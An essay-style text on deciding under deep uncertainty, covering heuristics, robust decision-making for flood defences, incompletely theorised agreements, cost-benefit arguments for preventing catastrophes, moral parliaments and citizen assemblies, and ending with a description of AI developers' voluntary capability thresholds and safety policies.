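Herbert Simon, an economist who studied how people choose with limited time and knowledge, distinguished substantive rationality, which concerns what to do, from procedural rationality, which concerns how to decide. *Heuristics for clueless agents* (Thorstad and Mogensen, 2020) illustrates the difference with Frank, who buys shares in a company because mysterious voices tell him to. On the evidence Frank has, those shares happen to be his best investment, so he makes the right choice in an irrational way.

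They use the distinction to address the problem philosophers call cluelessness. If the future could be as large as Bostrom supposes, the distant effects of almost any act could outweigh its immediate ones, and we usually have no idea what those distant effects are. Someone who gets up early might write a book that people still read in two thousand years, or might set off events that end in disaster. A person who wanted to do the most good could not tell whether to get up early, and a model detailed enough to settle the question would take years to build.

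Thorstad and Mogensen answer that we often know how to decide even when we don't know which act is best. Someone with a billion dollars to give away should gather a lot of evidence and build detailed models of each gift's possible long-term effects. Someone with $500 should hand the decision to a larger organisation if possible, and otherwise do a hurried version of the same research. Someone deciding whether to get up should think briefly about the day ahead and gather no evidence.

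A simple rule that ignores some of the available information is a heuristic. Heuristics save effort, and they can also be more accurate than complicated methods. Suppose we want to predict how many miles a car will last. Its make and model help, but adding the driver's weight tends to make the predictions worse, because the statistical model starts to fit coincidences in the data. The expected error of a prediction has three parts:

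expected error = irreducible error + bias² + variance.

Bias is a tendency to miss in the same direction, and variance is how much the predictions change when someone refits the model to new data. If the irreducible error is 5, a simple model with a bias of 3 and a variance of 4 has an expected error of 5 + 3² + 4 = 18. A complicated model with a bias of 1 and a variance of 16 has an expected error of 5 + 1² + 16 = 22.

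We know that simple rules can outperform complicated methods because people have tested them. For example, picking the tennis player whose name you recognise predicts the winner fairly well, which researchers could establish by checking match results. Nobody has observed how getting up early affects the year 3000. Thorstad and Mogensen reasonably treat this as grounds for distrusting complicated models of the far future, but it also means that nobody can show that simpler models give better results. Their advice about getting up is convincing mainly because we were already sure of it. Prior agreement is less help with the billion dollars, since people disagree about how to make that decision too.

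### From company rules to general methods

Organisations also use heuristics, but the ones researchers have studied tend to be narrow. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, had a "75% rule" for acquisitions under which it would buy only companies with no more than 75 employees, at least 75% of whom were engineers. The rule applies only to acquisitions, and most firms, such as restaurant chains, would be unwise to follow it even there because they don't need that many engineers.

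In *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics*, Thorstad (2025) asks whether organisations have anything as widely useful as satisficing, the heuristic of taking the first option that meets a set standard. A shopper who wants a ripe, unblemished apple for under three dollars a pound can stop looking as soon as she finds one. A government buying flood defences has more at stake, can pay for research, and has to get many people to agree on what would be acceptable. Thorstad thinks the methods analysts have developed for deep uncertainty suit such a government better than satisficing does. He counts these methods as heuristics because they leave out much information, and because they guide how people search for options and build a model as well as how they make the final choice. They also involve modelling and consultation, which a large organisation has the resources for. In a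 shorter version of the argument, *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, he adds that institutions need to explain their decisions more than individuals do, and that these methods help them do so.

Thorstad argues that a government can judge its procedures by their expected value without calculating expected value for each decision. This is a reply to the objection that the government should simply maximise expected value. Parents who calculated the expected value of each kindness would probably make their families miserable, so even someone who cares only about expected value should want them to act out of love. Similarly, a ministry may get better results if it doesn't try to do the full calculation. A complete probabilistic model would be enormously expensive under deep uncertainty, and Thorstad says that most reputable consultants would often refuse to build one.

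This makes his argument less useful to critics of expected value than it may appear. If the methods work, it may be because they tend to pick options with a high expected value, and someone who accepts all of Bostrom's premises could also use these methods.

Thorstad's evidence that these procedures work is weak. He points out that people developed them for the kinds of problem that modern institutions face. For example, the oil company Shell had to make long-term investments without knowing future oil prices or which regions would be stable. It therefore developed scenario planning, in which managers consider two to four detailed stories about the future. But companies also adopt methods because consultants sell them or competitors use them. An oil company that misjudges prices can also usually try again, which may not be possible after a catastrophe.

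### Robust decision-making, step by step

Thorstad's main example is robust decision-making, a method developed around 2000 by researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. He explains it with London's flood defences. The Thames Estuary 2100 project had to decide how high to build the river wall so that it would last until 2100, although climate models cannot reliably predict local water levels that far ahead. A wall that was too low could let the river flood central London, and one that was too high would waste billions of pounds.

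Planners list their options, model how each performs, and run the model over many possible futures. The table shows a very simple version with invented figures. Each figure is a total cost in billions of pounds, including £20 billion of damage if the water comes over the wall.

| Option | Small rise in water | Medium rise | Large rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 2 | 22 | 22 |
| Middle wall | 5 | 5 | 25 |
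| High wall | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Next, the planners look for the conditions in which each option fails. Suppose they count an option as failing when it costs over £3 billion more than the best wall for that future. The low wall fails if the rise is medium or large, and the middle wall fails if it is large. The high wall fails unless the rise is large, because a cheaper wall would have been enough.

The planners use this knowledge to look for a better design. An engineer might propose a low wall on foundations wide enough to carry a higher one later, at a total cost of £3 billion if the rise turns out small, £6 billion if it is medium and £10 billion if it is large. This extendable wall is never the cheapest option, but it is always within £1 billion of the cheapest. The planners then search for futures in which the new design fails, revise it again if they find any, and stop when another round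 would improve it too little to be worthwhile.

Critics complain that methods like this one use old choice rules under new names. Thorstad replies that the steps before the choice are new, and the example supports him. Maximin, minimax regret and expected value could each have been used to choose among the three original walls, but none of them would have produced the extendable one.

Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, describe an application by Robalino and Lempert, who studied how a government might reduce greenhouse gas emissions. They compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-efficient technology, and a combination of the two. Their model simulated a varied population whose decisions about energy affected the economy, which then affected later decisions. Some inputs were well known, such as the pre-industrial concentration of carbon dioxide (280 parts per million), but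 they could only give a range for others. There were far too many possible combinations of inputs to test, so they used a search algorithm to select 1,611.

Robalino and Lempert then let the five most important inputs vary, held the rest at their average values, and calculated how far each policy fell short of the best one in each future. They found that the combination could do better than the tax alone if people had varied preferences and either the new technologies brought increasing returns as production grew or people could learn about them by adopting them.

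They also reintroduced probabilities by mapping which policy was better for different chances that climate change would do severe damage and that the economy would depart from classical assumptions about learning and returns to scale. The combination was better when both chances were moderate or high. A government that used their results would still have to judge those two chances, but only roughly, which is a more modest claim than that it could do without probabilities, and easier to believe.

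According to *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems*, analysts have used such methods most often in water management. RAND's *Addressing Climate Change in Local Water Agency Plans* tested the long-term plan of the El Dorado Irrigation District, in California's Sierra Nevada, in more than 50 futures with different assumptions about climate, urban growth and new supplies. RAND researchers also tested the 2005 plan of the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which then served about 800,000 people in Southern California, alongside nine strategies that could adapt over time.

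The method suits water agencies because engineers can model reservoirs and pipes, and much of the disagreement is therefore about which numbers to put into the model. Thorstad says that robust decision-making applies to any problem that people understand well enough to model this way. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, nobody has a tested model that connects advances in AI to human extinction. Running an untested one a thousand times would mostly show what follows from its builder's guesses. A health ministry could still use the method for a narrower question, such as whether its hospitals would cope with different kinds of pandemic.

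### Triggers and muddling through

The extendable wall is part of an adaptive plan, in which planners act now, choose which measurements to watch, and specify in advance the reading that will trigger the next step. RAND's *Metropolitan Water District of Southern California Case Study* describes an agency that has tested its long-term plans against a wide range of uncertainties since 2010 and used the results in an adaptive strategy. *Climate Change and Water Utility Planning* presents the same agency as an example of using robust decision-making to identify triggers.

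A trigger has to leave enough time to act. If raising the wall takes 15 years and the water rises by one centimetre a year, work has to start while at least 15 centimetres of margin remain. If the rise might speed up to three centimetres a year, the margin has to be 45 centimetres. The same arithmetic applies to the capability thresholds at which AI developers have said they will strengthen their safeguards, although AI systems can improve far less steadily than the sea rises. Somebody also has to set money aside and give an official the power to spend it. Otherwise a later government that is short of money can call the trigger too cautious and move it.

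Many organisations adapt without any such plan. In 1959 the political scientist Charles Lindblom defended what he called "muddling through". He argued that officials cannot list every value and every option before they choose, and that they rarely try. They compare a few policies that differ slightly from the current policy, adopt one, see what happens and adjust. Because each step is small, they can usually correct a mistake before it does much harm. Chugg's proposal to try solutions and correct what goes wrong is similar, although he reached it through Popper.

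Another political scientist, Yehezkel Dror, replied in 1964 that muddling through works only if present policies are broadly satisfactory and neither the problem nor the means of dealing with it changes much. A health ministry that adjusts its influenza vaccination programme each winter meets those conditions, but a ministry regulating a technology nobody had five years ago has no satisfactory policy to adjust. Some measures also cannot begin as small steps. A flood wall with a gap may protect nobody, so officials who built one gradually would learn almost nothing about whether it worked until they had finished.

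### Does counting futures bring the probabilities back?

Researchers who use robust decision-making often recommend robust satisficing, which here means choosing the option that does well enough in the most futures. Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether this rule relies on the probabilities it is supposed to avoid.

Suppose the planners run ten futures: four with a small rise in the water, three with a medium rise and three with a large one. An option passes in a future if it comes within £3 billion of the best option there. Of the three original walls, the middle one passes in seven futures, the low one in four and the high one in three, so the middle wall ranks first. If the planners had instead chosen one future with a small rise, two with a medium rise and seven with a large one, the high wall would have passed in seven and ranked first. Counting passes gives the same ranking as treating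 the ten futures as equally likely and ranking the options by their chance of passing. The share of futures of each kind therefore acts as a probability, even if the planners didn't intend it to.

Analysts can avoid part of this problem by counting the reasonable probability estimates on which an option has a satisfactory expected value, instead of counting futures. Mogensen and Thorstad think this version is easier to defend. Exactly one future will happen, so giving weights to futures looks just like giving them probabilities. But the evidence may not make any single estimate the correct one, and in that case the weight on an estimate cannot be the probability that it is correct. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how many people this will persuade, partly because analysts in the field often describe the probabilities as unknown, which suggests that correct ones exist. Analysts also more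 commonly count futures, and this defence does not apply to that method.

A simpler answer is for the planners not to count futures at all. They can report that the middle wall fails only if the rise is large, which is true however many such futures they ran, and leave the decision to officials. Lempert and his colleagues describe their method as a way to reduce a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for decision-makers to consider. But an official who then chooses the middle wall has decided that a large rise is unlikely enough to risk. This is still a judgement of probability, though a much less precise one than Bostrom's calculations require.

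### Why settle for good enough?

The pass mark can matter as much as the choice of futures. If the planners accepted costs of up to £7 billion more than the best option, the high wall would pass in all ten of the original futures and beat the middle wall. Further modelling cannot show whether £3 billion or £7 billion is right, because that depends on how much people would spend to avoid a flood. Mogensen and Thorstad found no guidance in the literature on how to set this figure, and presume that decision-makers choose it for themselves.

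A pass mark also doesn't show how badly an option fails. Wasting £7 billion on the high wall when the rise is small counts as one failure, and so does building the middle wall when the rise is large and London floods. The planners could add a separate requirement that the city not flood, and anyone who used the method for extinction risk would need a similar one. But they would then be deciding which harms matter most, and people who disagree about values will disagree about that too.

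*Tough enough?* argues for using a pass mark, instead of looking for the option that is best on the most estimates, by treating each reasonable probability estimate as a voter. Suppose 60% of the voters prefer a combined tax and subsidy, and 40% prefer a tax alone. If each votes only for a favourite, the combination wins. But if the ballot lists two combinations, one with a larger subsidy, and the 60% split evenly between them, each gets 30% and the tax wins. A pass mark works like approval voting, in which people vote for every option they find acceptable. Most voters who accept one combination would presumably accept the other, so listing both does no harm. This matters because anyone can divide a policy into as many versions as they like.

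The argument also counts against the usual form of robust decision-making because, like minimax regret, it judges each option against the best one available. Suppose someone proposes a £1 billion embankment that holds only if the rise is small. In the four futures where that happens, the middle wall now costs £4 billion more than the cheapest option, so it fails in all of them and passes in only three futures out of ten. The low wall still passes in four and now beats it, although neither wall has changed. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer a fixed standard, such as a total cost of no more than £6 billion. Adding the embankment would not affect whether the middle wall met that standard.

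They also think a fixed standard suits catastrophes better than one based on regret. A runaway greenhouse effect that made the Earth uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it. But every policy would then be as good as the best available, so every policy would pass a test based on regret. They acknowledge that other voting systems may be better than approval voting, including some that need no pass mark. They give a reason to prefer a policy that is good enough to one that is best in a particular sense, but not a full defence of choosing what is good enough.

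Involving more people can make the choice of standard less arbitrary. *Water Utility Framework*, a guide to robust decision-making for water companies, starts with "participatory scoping" and ends with deliberation about trade-offs. This process at least makes the value judgements visible. It is easier for a water company, whose customers can attend meetings, than for a government worried about extinction, which would need to consult future generations.

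### Learning from disasters that did not happen

People have reason to trust a heuristic when they use it often and can see the results. A water agency goes through several droughts in a generation and finds out whether its reserves were large enough. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that robust decision-making is too new for anyone to have observed the long-run results of the policies it recommends. Existing studies look at how decision-makers use the method and what they think of it.

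This is in tension with Thorstad's claim, in his own paper on institutions, that such methods often produce good decisions at moderate cost. He cites evidence that traditional methods have done badly under deep uncertainty. But *Tough enough?*, which he co-wrote, says this evidence would not favour robust decision-making over any other alternative, including those not yet developed.

Nobody can learn from human extinction after it happens, and long periods of safety provide little evidence about the risk. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% a year, the probability of going 80 years without one would be 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45%. If the chance were 0.1% a year, the probability would be about 92%. Eighty years without nuclear war therefore favour the lower figure by only about two to one.

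Near misses add some information. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Soviet engineers learned that their satellites could mistake sunlight for a missile launch, a fault they could work on, but not how often a different officer would have believed the warning. One organisation might treat such an incident as proof that its safeguards work, and another might conclude that it was lucky. A rule that every near miss must be reviewed is still worth having, but reviewers can't use it to decide which conclusion to draw.

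Smaller disasters are better evidence about larger ones when both have the same causes. After a laboratory leak, investigators can find out how the containment failed, and other laboratories can check for the same fault. Investigators would learn much less from the leak about a pathogen that somebody designed to spread and released on purpose.

### An answer from economics?

An online debate in 2026 was about whether economists had already found institutional answers to cluelessness. Post-Keynesian economists build on John Maynard Keynes's view that some uncertainty cannot be expressed as a probability, however much data we collect. One reason they give is that people's expectations help create the future they are trying to predict. For example, a bank fails if enough investors expect it to fail and withdraw their money.

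One contributor suggested applying ideas from the economists G. L. S. Shackle and Hyman Minsky to catastrophic risk. Shackle wrote about decisions that nobody can repeat, because making them destroys the conditions in which they arose. Many decisions about extinction risk fit this description. Minsky recommended institutions that limit the damage when people turn out to be wrong, such as a central bank that lends to other banks in a panic. The contributor also argued that we should prefer reversible actions and be slow to disrupt conventions that help people cope with uncertainty.

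Critics replied that heuristics like these do not solve the problem. A heuristic may favour an option without explaining why its consequences would be better, and if we are clueless about the long-run effects of a policy, we should be just as clueless about the effects of a new institution. This is a good objection for someone who wants to do the most good across all of time, but a central bank has a narrower aim. It has duties to the people of one country over the next few years, and it has records of earlier panics. Even if the critics are right about cluelessness, they have shown only that concern for total consequences gives no guidance. People can still act on other obligations, such as a government's duty to protect its citizens.

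The proposals have other weaknesses. One convention Keynes described, assuming that things will go on much as they are, is useful on most days but a poor guide to a technology that changes quickly. Minsky himself argued that long periods of stability encourage investors to take greater risks, so an institution that prevents small crises for years may help cause a large one. Similarly, a large vaccine stockpile could make a government more relaxed about dangerous research.

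The preference for reversible actions is more useful, because an official can often tell which of two policies would be easier to undo without estimating any probabilities. A government can lift a pause on an experiment next year, but it cannot recall an organism that has spread. But waiting can be irreversible too. If a rival laboratory is about to release a dangerous product, a government that waits a month to keep all its options open may lose the best one.

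### What is left for a theory

Procedures can do much of what is needed to assess a risk, but they cannot make up for the lack of a tested model. Where such a model exists, procedures can allow an organisation to rely on a rough judgement about one or two conditions instead of a precise probability. They can also make the choice of decision rule less important by helping the organisation find an option that comes close to the best in every future, like the extendable wall, since most rules would accept it. If nobody can find such an option, the organisation has to weigh one kind of failure against another, and it cannot learn how to do that by simulating more futures.

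Procedures help least in defining a catastrophe. Two ministries could run the same pandemic model on the same scenarios and still approve different plans, because one wanted to prevent any global catastrophe and the other only an existential one. A procedure also cannot determine how a foundation should divide its money between London's flood defences and a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction. The foundation could set a minimum standard for each project and find good ways to meet both without learning how much money each should get.

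## Can people who disagree about theory still act together?

Two ministries that define catastrophe differently may still want to buy the same vaccine, and they can share the cost without first agreeing on a definition.

### Agreeing on the result

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this kind of bargain an incompletely theorised agreement. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) describes how people who disagree about first principles settle legal disputes. They agree on the result and on a fairly narrow reason for it, and say no more than the case requires. A utilitarian and a Kantian, who thinks some acts are wrong whatever good they do, can both support a speed limit because it prevents accidents. If they are arguing about an abstraction, they can move to something more specific.

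People can also agree on an abstraction and disagree about the particulars. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007), Sunstein says that phrases such as "freedom of speech" make it possible to write constitutions, because people who would decide particular cases differently can all accept the phrases. Similarly, Bostrom and someone who hopes for a quiet agricultural future could both promise to protect "humanity's potential". But a ministry has to budget for particular things, so it needs people to agree on those, even if they disagree about theory.

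Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied Sunstein's idea to the dispute in AI policy between two loosely defined camps, one concerned with present harms such as biased algorithms and the other with what much more powerful systems might do later. They think an incompletely theorised agreement is suitable when a dispute is unlikely to be resolved soon and both sides share an urgent practical problem. For example, both camps might support policies against AI-generated disinformation, the first to protect the next election and the second to keep society able to reason clearly when a larger danger arrives. Their other examples are norms for publishing research that criminals could misuse, limits on military AI, and rules against systems that manipulate people.

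They argue that a divided field has less influence, and support this with three cases. A public quarrel between two nanotechnologists in 2003 reduced their subject to a caricature. Biologists who met at Asilomar in California in 1975 agreed on standards for experiments with recombinant DNA, and scientists who opposed missile defences helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The two agreements show that people can accept a rule for a laboratory or a weapon without sharing a philosophy. However, three chosen cases cannot show that unity usually works, and the missile treaty also needed two governments that wanted it.

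Stix and Maas acknowledge three drawbacks. Because the parties never examine their deeper disagreement, they may not know which new development will break the agreement. They may also settle on a policy too early, when further argument would have led them all to prefer another. Finally, they may agree only on words, promising that developers will "ensure responsible AI development" without committing anyone to something concrete, such as a certification scheme with named tests. Such a vague promise could be worse than no agreement, since it discourages people from discussing their differences and still leaves officials with nothing to carry out.

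### What nearly everyone can accept

Extinction is the easiest catastrophe to agree about, because a disaster that caused it would probably kill everyone alive. A utilitarian would count the happiness lost, a Kantian might object that someone recklessly endangered billions of people, and most parents would need no theory to oppose it. A few philosophers think it is wrong to create new people and might welcome a peaceful end to humanity, but they can still oppose a pandemic that kills eight billion.

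This agreement does not extend to Parfit's claim that the last 1% of deaths matter most. In one survey, only 23% of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with a disaster that nearly caused it. The share rose to 50% when researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when researchers told them to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

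So the common ground is mainly that mass death is terrible. It covers global catastrophes that humanity would survive, and leaves out permanent stagnation.

### Counting only people alive today

Suppose a government could cut the risk of extinction over the next decade by 0.1 percentage points, and cared only about its own 330 million citizens. The reduction would save 330,000,000 × 0.001 = 330,000 lives in expectation. At $10 million per life, the reduction would be worth $3.3 trillion.

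Carl Shulman, who defended the time of perils, and the philosopher Elliott Thornley make a more cautious version of this argument for the United States in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*. They consider catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people. The world has fewer than 9 billion, so they put each American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe at 5/9 or more. Reducing the risk of one by 0.1 percentage points would then save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the range that the US Department of Transportation uses, for a total of $1.27 trillion. They then assume that the government pays immediately and gets the whole benefit ten years later, so discounting at 7% a year reduces the total to $646 billion.

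About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the benefit to them alone is about $517 billion. Shulman and Thornley expect their programme to cost less than $400 billion over the decade. The programme includes prototype vaccines, a network that checks waterways and wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy, and research on AI safety.

This argument avoids longtermism, but it still needs probabilities. They combine Ord's estimates for AI and engineered pandemics with his 5% for a full-scale nuclear war to get a starting risk of 17% over a century, or about 1.85% over a decade. The cut of 0.1 percentage points is their own judgement. They ask readers to imagine a large number of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. If the true risk were a tenth of their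 figure and the programme removed the same share of it, the benefit would be about $65 billion and the programme would fail the cost-benefit test. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that nobody can rule this out.

Most of the spending has better support than that. Pandemic measures account for about $300 billion of their itemised $320 billion, and a footnote in their chapter justifies these measures by the damage from ordinary pandemics. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, so the chance is roughly 1% a year. Cutting it to 0.8% would be worth 0.002 × $16 trillion = $32 billion a year, and the measures cost about $30 billion a year. The margin is thin, and the estimated frequency is based on very few pandemics, but epidemiologists can at least check it against a record.

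AI has no such record, but its share of the cost is at most $10 billion over the decade. On the chapter's cautious figures, that spending would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. An official could accept that without believing Ord's estimate of one in ten, but would still be judging a probability.

A longtermist would spend far more. If the catastrophe were extinction, Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives would make the same reduction in risk worth 10¹³ lives, over 50 million times as many as 181,500. A government that acted on that figure might cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in risk, and Shulman and Thornley think it would lose the support of most of its citizens. Longtermists can reply that they also recognise limits on what a government may demand of people. Ord's long-term target in *The Precipice* is 1% of the world's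 output, which would not be ruinous. But a ministry can't work out where to stop spending from a belief in limits alone, whereas it can from cost-benefit analysis.

They also argue that their policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a longtermist one, because the best measures pass the ordinary test and later ones add less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen escapes and infects many people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer laboratories that halved the first chance would reduce the total risk by half a percentage point, as would early detection that halved the second. Once a government has one of these measures, though, adding the other reduces the risk by only a quarter of a point.

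This is plausible for laboratories but much less certain for AI. The measures they list as too expensive to pass an ordinary cost-benefit analysis include paying researchers high salaries to work on something other than dangerous technology. If slowing AI were the only thing that worked, the two policies would differ greatly.

Refuges are another point of difference. A bunker from which a few thousand survivors could rebuild civilisation would save hardly anyone alive today, so it fails the ordinary cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley would let longtermists persuade their fellow citizens to pay for one. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. Future people would then count to the extent that present voters care about them.

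### Dividing the money or the votes

Cremer and Kemp point out that methods for weighing all moral views in one calculation tend to let total utilitarianism outweigh the others once the future population is large. A foundation that used such a method and gave longtermism only a 5% chance of being right would still credit the AI grant that Masrani criticised with 5,000 expected lives, against about three for malaria nets, so it would never fund the nets.

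Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, avoided this by dividing its money. Holden Karnofsky, then its head, described the policy in 2016 as worldview diversification. The foundation puts substantial resources behind each worldview it finds plausible and tries to do as much good as possible by that worldview's standards. One budget might go to people alive now, one to animals and one to the long-term future. One of Karnofsky's reasons was diminishing returns, since the first $10 million in a neglected field usually achieves more than the tenth $10 million. Another was that expertise in several fields would be useful if the foundation changed its mind.

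The policy keeps all the money from going to one view, but no theory determines how to divide it. Staff who are 5% confident in longtermism could give it 5% of the money, or more because its stakes are higher, and they have no common unit for settling the question. Fixed budgets can also be wasteful. If the longtermist team runs out of good projects in a year when the animal welfare team has more than it can fund, both might do better if the first team lent money to the second.

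Bargaining is the main idea behind the moral parliament, which Bostrom proposed in 2009 after working on it with Ord. Someone unsure about ethics imagines a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to how likely it is to be true. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides.

Suppose 45 delegates care about people alive today, 35 about the long-term future and 20 about personal liberty. One bill would build refuges. The longtermists want it badly, but the other two groups mildly oppose the expense, so it would fail by 65 votes to 35. A second bill would introduce mass surveillance to catch terrorists. The liberty delegates detest it, but the other two groups mildly favour it, so it would pass by 80 votes to 20. The longtermists can offer to oppose surveillance if the liberty delegates support the refuges. Both groups then get what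 they care about most, because the refuge bill passes by 55 votes to 45 and the surveillance bill fails by the same margin.

A bloc with 51% of the seats would have no need to bargain, so Bostrom added a rule that delegates must act as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the vote, even though the option with the most votes actually wins. The majority would then have a reason to make concessions, because gaining more votes would raise its supposed chance of winning above 51%.

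One person imagines this parliament, assigns its seats, and has to guess what the delegates would agree to. A foundation could follow the procedure faithfully and still give 90 seats to theories popular among its staff. The method is for people who doubt their own views, and it doesn't account for the public's views, which may be different.

### Letting citizens decide

Cremer and Kemp want the public to have real votes. They propose assemblies in which citizens from around the world discuss the futures they prefer, and surveys of public views on extinction. They want the field to recruit from many more countries, professions and moral traditions. They also say that policies meant to reduce existential risk should go through deliberative assemblies and then be approved by a wider group of citizens, who will bear the risk.

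One of their arguments is that diverse groups make better judgements. They rely on a 2004 theorem by the economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page. In Hong and Page's model, each person has a fixed method of improving a solution and eventually gets stuck. In a group, when one person gets stuck, another continues from there. Suppose the best solver gets stuck at a solution worth 80. Nine people who think like her will get stuck there too, but someone who reaches only 60 alone may know how to get from 80 to 95. According to the theorem, under certain conditions, a group drawn at random from a large enough pool will almost surely beat a group of the best individual solvers.

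The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that Hong and Page's result follows nearly entirely from the theorem's assumptions. The model assumes that no single person always finds the best solution, and that for any worse solution somebody in the pool can improve it. It also allows the pool to contain many copies of each solver. In a large enough pool, the "best" group is therefore made up of copies of one person, who sometimes gets stuck, while the random group is large enough to include every method, so someone in it can always improve on a worse solution. Thompson concluded that the theorem was mathematically trivial and could not support claims about real groups of people. She also thought that Hong and Page's computer simulations showed the benefits of randomness, not of diversity, though the philosopher Daniel Singer has since defended their interpretation.

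The theorem also assumes that everyone scores solutions in the same way and can recognise a better one when somebody finds it. This limitation matters more here, because people who disagree about whether a stagnant but peaceful future is a catastrophe do not score solutions in the same way, and nobody can check a proposal for preventing extinction by trying it.

Page has a simpler result that suits forecasting better. The squared error of a group's average guess equals the average squared error of its members' guesses minus the variance of those guesses. If a river will rise 50 centimetres and two people guess 40 and 64, their squared errors are 100 and 196, which average 148. The variance of their guesses is 144, so the group's average guess of 52 has a squared error of 148 − 144 = 4. The result supports inviting people who make different mistakes. But accuracy counts as much as diversity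 in the formula, so it does not support Cremer and Kemp's claim that gains from diversity exceed gains from making individuals more accurate.

They also argue from history that democracies prevent famines, though not malnutrition, and fight fewer wars, and that women's suffrage made violent conflict even less likely. In surveys, the public shows little support for using nuclear weapons and strong support for action on climate change. Citizens' assemblies on climate have recommended sweeping policies, including laws against ecocide, the mass destruction of nature. From all this, they conclude that voters would restrain leaders who wanted to gamble with everyone's lives.

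This is better evidence that democracy restrains reckless governments than that it can prepare for rare disasters. COVID-19 killed over 1.2 million Americans, yet when Congress turned the Build Back Better bill into the Inflation Reduction Act in 2022, it dropped $2.7 billion for preventing future pandemics. Shulman and Thornley blame widespread ignorance of the risks and politicians' weak incentives to act on them. An assembly that studied the subject for several weekends might do better than Congress, but somebody would have to choose its members, its experts and its question. Caution can also be misplaced. Cremer and Kemp mention complaints that citizens are too afraid of nuclear power, and a country that closes its reactors may burn more coal.

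Another objection is that people who do not yet exist cannot vote, although they will live with the results. An electorate could approve a technology that enriched it and left the danger to its grandchildren. Governments can appoint somebody to speak for future people, as Wales has done since 2016 with its Future Generations Commissioner, but it is hard to say how much weight that person's views should have. If everyone in Bostrom's cautious estimate had a vote, future people would outnumber us by more than a million to one, which would in effect settle the dispute in favor of longtermism. But if possible people have no claim to exist, as some philosophers think, perhaps they should have no vote on whether humanity survives.

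This objection means that a vote among living people can make a decision legitimate to them without showing that it is fair to everyone it affects. It applies to decisions by experts too, because future people did not elect the experts either.

### Where agreement gives out

People who agree on preventing mass death may agree less about how much to spend on it. Someone who counts only present citizens should stop when another billion dollars would save more of them if spent on road safety or hospitals. A total utilitarian should keep spending long after that. Both can support the first $400 billion but disagree about spending more.

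They also disagree about which risks to prioritize. By Ord's estimates, an AI catastrophe is only twice as likely over the next century as a full-scale nuclear war, but the existential risk from AI is a hundred times that from nuclear war. Someone who wants to save lives this century would therefore put much more of a fixed budget into nuclear diplomacy than a person who cares mainly about permanent loss. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge this difference but think it would have little effect on existential risk, because the best AI and pandemic projects would get funding either way.

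The hardest disagreement is about whether to slow a dangerous technology or steer it towards safer forms. Suppose that slowing AI for ten years would cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points but delay medical treatments that would have saved a million Americans. The lower risk would save 330,000 Americans in expectation, so someone who counts only Americans alive today should oppose the delay. A longtermist who accepts Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives should support it.

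People may change sides if the proposal is to halt technological progress permanently. A transhumanist would regard a permanent halt as a catastrophe in itself, while someone content with life as it is might accept it for the sake of safety. Ord warns that giving up all further technological progress would eventually leave humanity to die from natural hazards. Cremer and Kemp answer that they have seen no convincing analysis showing that better-funded present technology could not protect us. They also see no reason why people could not develop defences against asteroids and volcanoes without pursuing more dangerous inventions.

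People on both sides could still agree that developers should test powerful AI systems before releasing them, since testing is cheap and helps anyone who wants to know how dangerous the systems are. But they would need to agree beforehand on what happens when a system fails a test. Otherwise, the first bad result will restart the argument about slowing down, when the developer has already spent its money and wants to release the product.

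## How have AI developers' own risk rules worked in practice?

Several AI developers have written voluntary rules for what to do when a system fails a test. They wrote them while experts still disagreed about how likely an AI catastrophe is. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Within a few months, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies, according to Anthropic's (2026) post announcing the third version of its own.

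### How a capability threshold works

The developer first names an ability that could do great harm, such as helping somebody with little training to make a biological weapon. It then sets a capability threshold, a level of that ability at which it promises to apply stronger safeguards. It tests its models during training and before release, and tries to draw out everything they can do, because a weak test could make a dangerous model look safe. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer must add the safeguards before going further. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they also set conditions for halting development if the safeguards were not good enough.

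OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two thresholds. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model with Critical capability could open up entirely new routes, so OpenAI also needs safeguards during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

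These rules avoid most of the disputes about existential risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage, which is far below the death of a tenth of humanity. Someone can support the rule without caring about Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives. The developer needs to know what its model can do, which it can test, but not the probability of a catastrophe.

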